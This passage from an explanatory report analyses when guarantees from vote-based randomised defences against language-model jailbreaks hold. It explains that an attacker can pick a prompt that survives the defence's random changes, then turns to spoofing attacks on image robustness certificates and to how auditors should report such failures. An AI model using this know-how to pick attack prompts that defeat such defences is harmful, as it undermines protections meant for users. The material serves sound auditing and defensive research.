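In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, the prompt has the dimensions above, k is 6 and ε is 0.05. α falls to 0.929, and the chance that a vote over ten copies fails rises to at most about 1 in 48,000. They recommend ten copies to reach a 95% chance of defence, but by their formula two would give 99.5%.

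The original assumption is overly conservative, as they describe it, only for copies with fewer than k changes, because it assumes that the attack always succeeds on them. It is optimistic about copies with k or more changes, so the original formula overstates the protection if some attacks survive those changes.

The revised guarantee also has a weakness, because the theorem requires ε for the particular attack prompt, but its users estimate ε from a fitted curve that averages over many prompts. An average of 5% could mean that every attack prompt succeeds on 5% of its altered copies, or that one prompt in 20 succeeds on nearly all of them and the other 19 on none. In the second case, an attacker would choose that one prompt, and the vote would fail against it almost every time, however many copies the defence used.

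The same ambiguity affects the evidence against the original assumption. If each prompt had a sharp cut-off at a different k, the average success rate would also fall gradually. A success rate that stays above zero after many changes is harder to explain this way, although mistakes by the judge could contribute to it.

If the assumption is false for a prompt, the original formula gives no lower bound on the chance that the defence succeeds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the result with the explicit condition that k can't exceed either the number of characters the defence changes or the length of the added text. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attack that survives every change the defence can make.

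Anyone who measures a larger ε can recalculate the revised guarantee. If a new attack still succeeded on 60% of copies with at least six changes, α in the worked case could be as low as 0.39, and the guaranteed chance of defence would fall to about 34% with ten copies and 2% with 100. More copies make the vote less random, which helps the defence when most copies are harmless and the attacker when most are not.

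*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited defences for language models and found that assumptions of this kind fail for some of them. Such a failure does not disprove the theorem, which would require a prompt that satisfies the assumption and still defeats the vote more often than the formula allows. The ordinary smoothing certificate is easier to test because it doesn't rely on the attack being fragile.

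### How much a narrow guarantee is worth

Researchers disagree about whether it is useful to certify robustness within small distances. Mangal and colleagues defend doing so for ℓₚ norms, the family of distance measures that includes Euclidean length. They see resistance to small perturbations as a minimal requirement for any model used in a security-critical system, because a model that changes its answer after an invisible change is unsafe whatever else it can resist. They also argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person". One could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a certificate based on the second network would then be worthless.

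Distance is a crude substitute for similarity, but it makes proof possible. Within the certified radius, the proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues note that methods developed for small distances can extend to other kinds of changes. For example, researchers have certified a range of rotation angles for images instead of a range of pixel changes.

Cullen and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that attackers need not stay within a limit that researchers chose because it made a proof possible. A slight rotation can change many pixel values by a large amount and still look harmless. Even an attacker who makes only small changes may measure them differently from the certificate. If the certificate covers changes up to Euclidean length R and the attacker limits only the largest change to any one value, the certificate rules out a successful attack only when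 the attacker's limit is at most R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. For a radius of 0.64, this is about 2.9 steps out of 255 on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.4 of a step on an ImageNet image.

They also worry that the word "guarantee" will mislead people. An operator who believes that a certified model is secure may neglect other protections, turning certification into what they call "security theater". This prediction about human behaviour is plausible, but the user studies they cite are about differential privacy.

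The spoofing attacks support part of each argument. They show that small Euclidean distances leave out changes that matter, so a certificate is not enough to secure a system. But they do not weaken the case for robustness inside the radius as a minimal requirement, since a classifier without it would be even easier to attack. Mangal and colleagues hope that certification will end the contest between attackers and defenders, but so far it can do so only within the radius. Outside the radius the contest continues, with GhostCert improving on the Shadow Attack.

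### Reporting these failures

An auditor should report what happened to the system separately from what happened to the certificate.

| What the auditor found | Certificate | System |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed probability below the floor, within the budget | Contradicted | May still give the right answer |
| A wrong label, outside the budget | Not contradicted | Failed |
| A wrong label with its own large radius, further away than the sum of the radii | Neither certificate contradicted | Failed, with a misleading sign of safety |
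| A successful attack that does not satisfy the guarantee's assumption | Does not apply | Failed |

For a spoofed certificate, the report should give the length of the perturbation, both radii and the success rate, and count abstentions separately. An auditor who claims that people cannot see the change should support the claim by comparing the altered image with the original. For a conditional guarantee, the report should state whether the auditor tested the assumption on the same prompts that defeated the system, and how often those prompts still worked after the defence's random changes.

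For the GhostCert example, the finding could read: "The system gave an altered image a wrong label and certified that label with a radius of 1.23. The alteration had a length of 4, larger than the original image's certified radius of 0.40. The system failed under an attack that the certificate does not cover."
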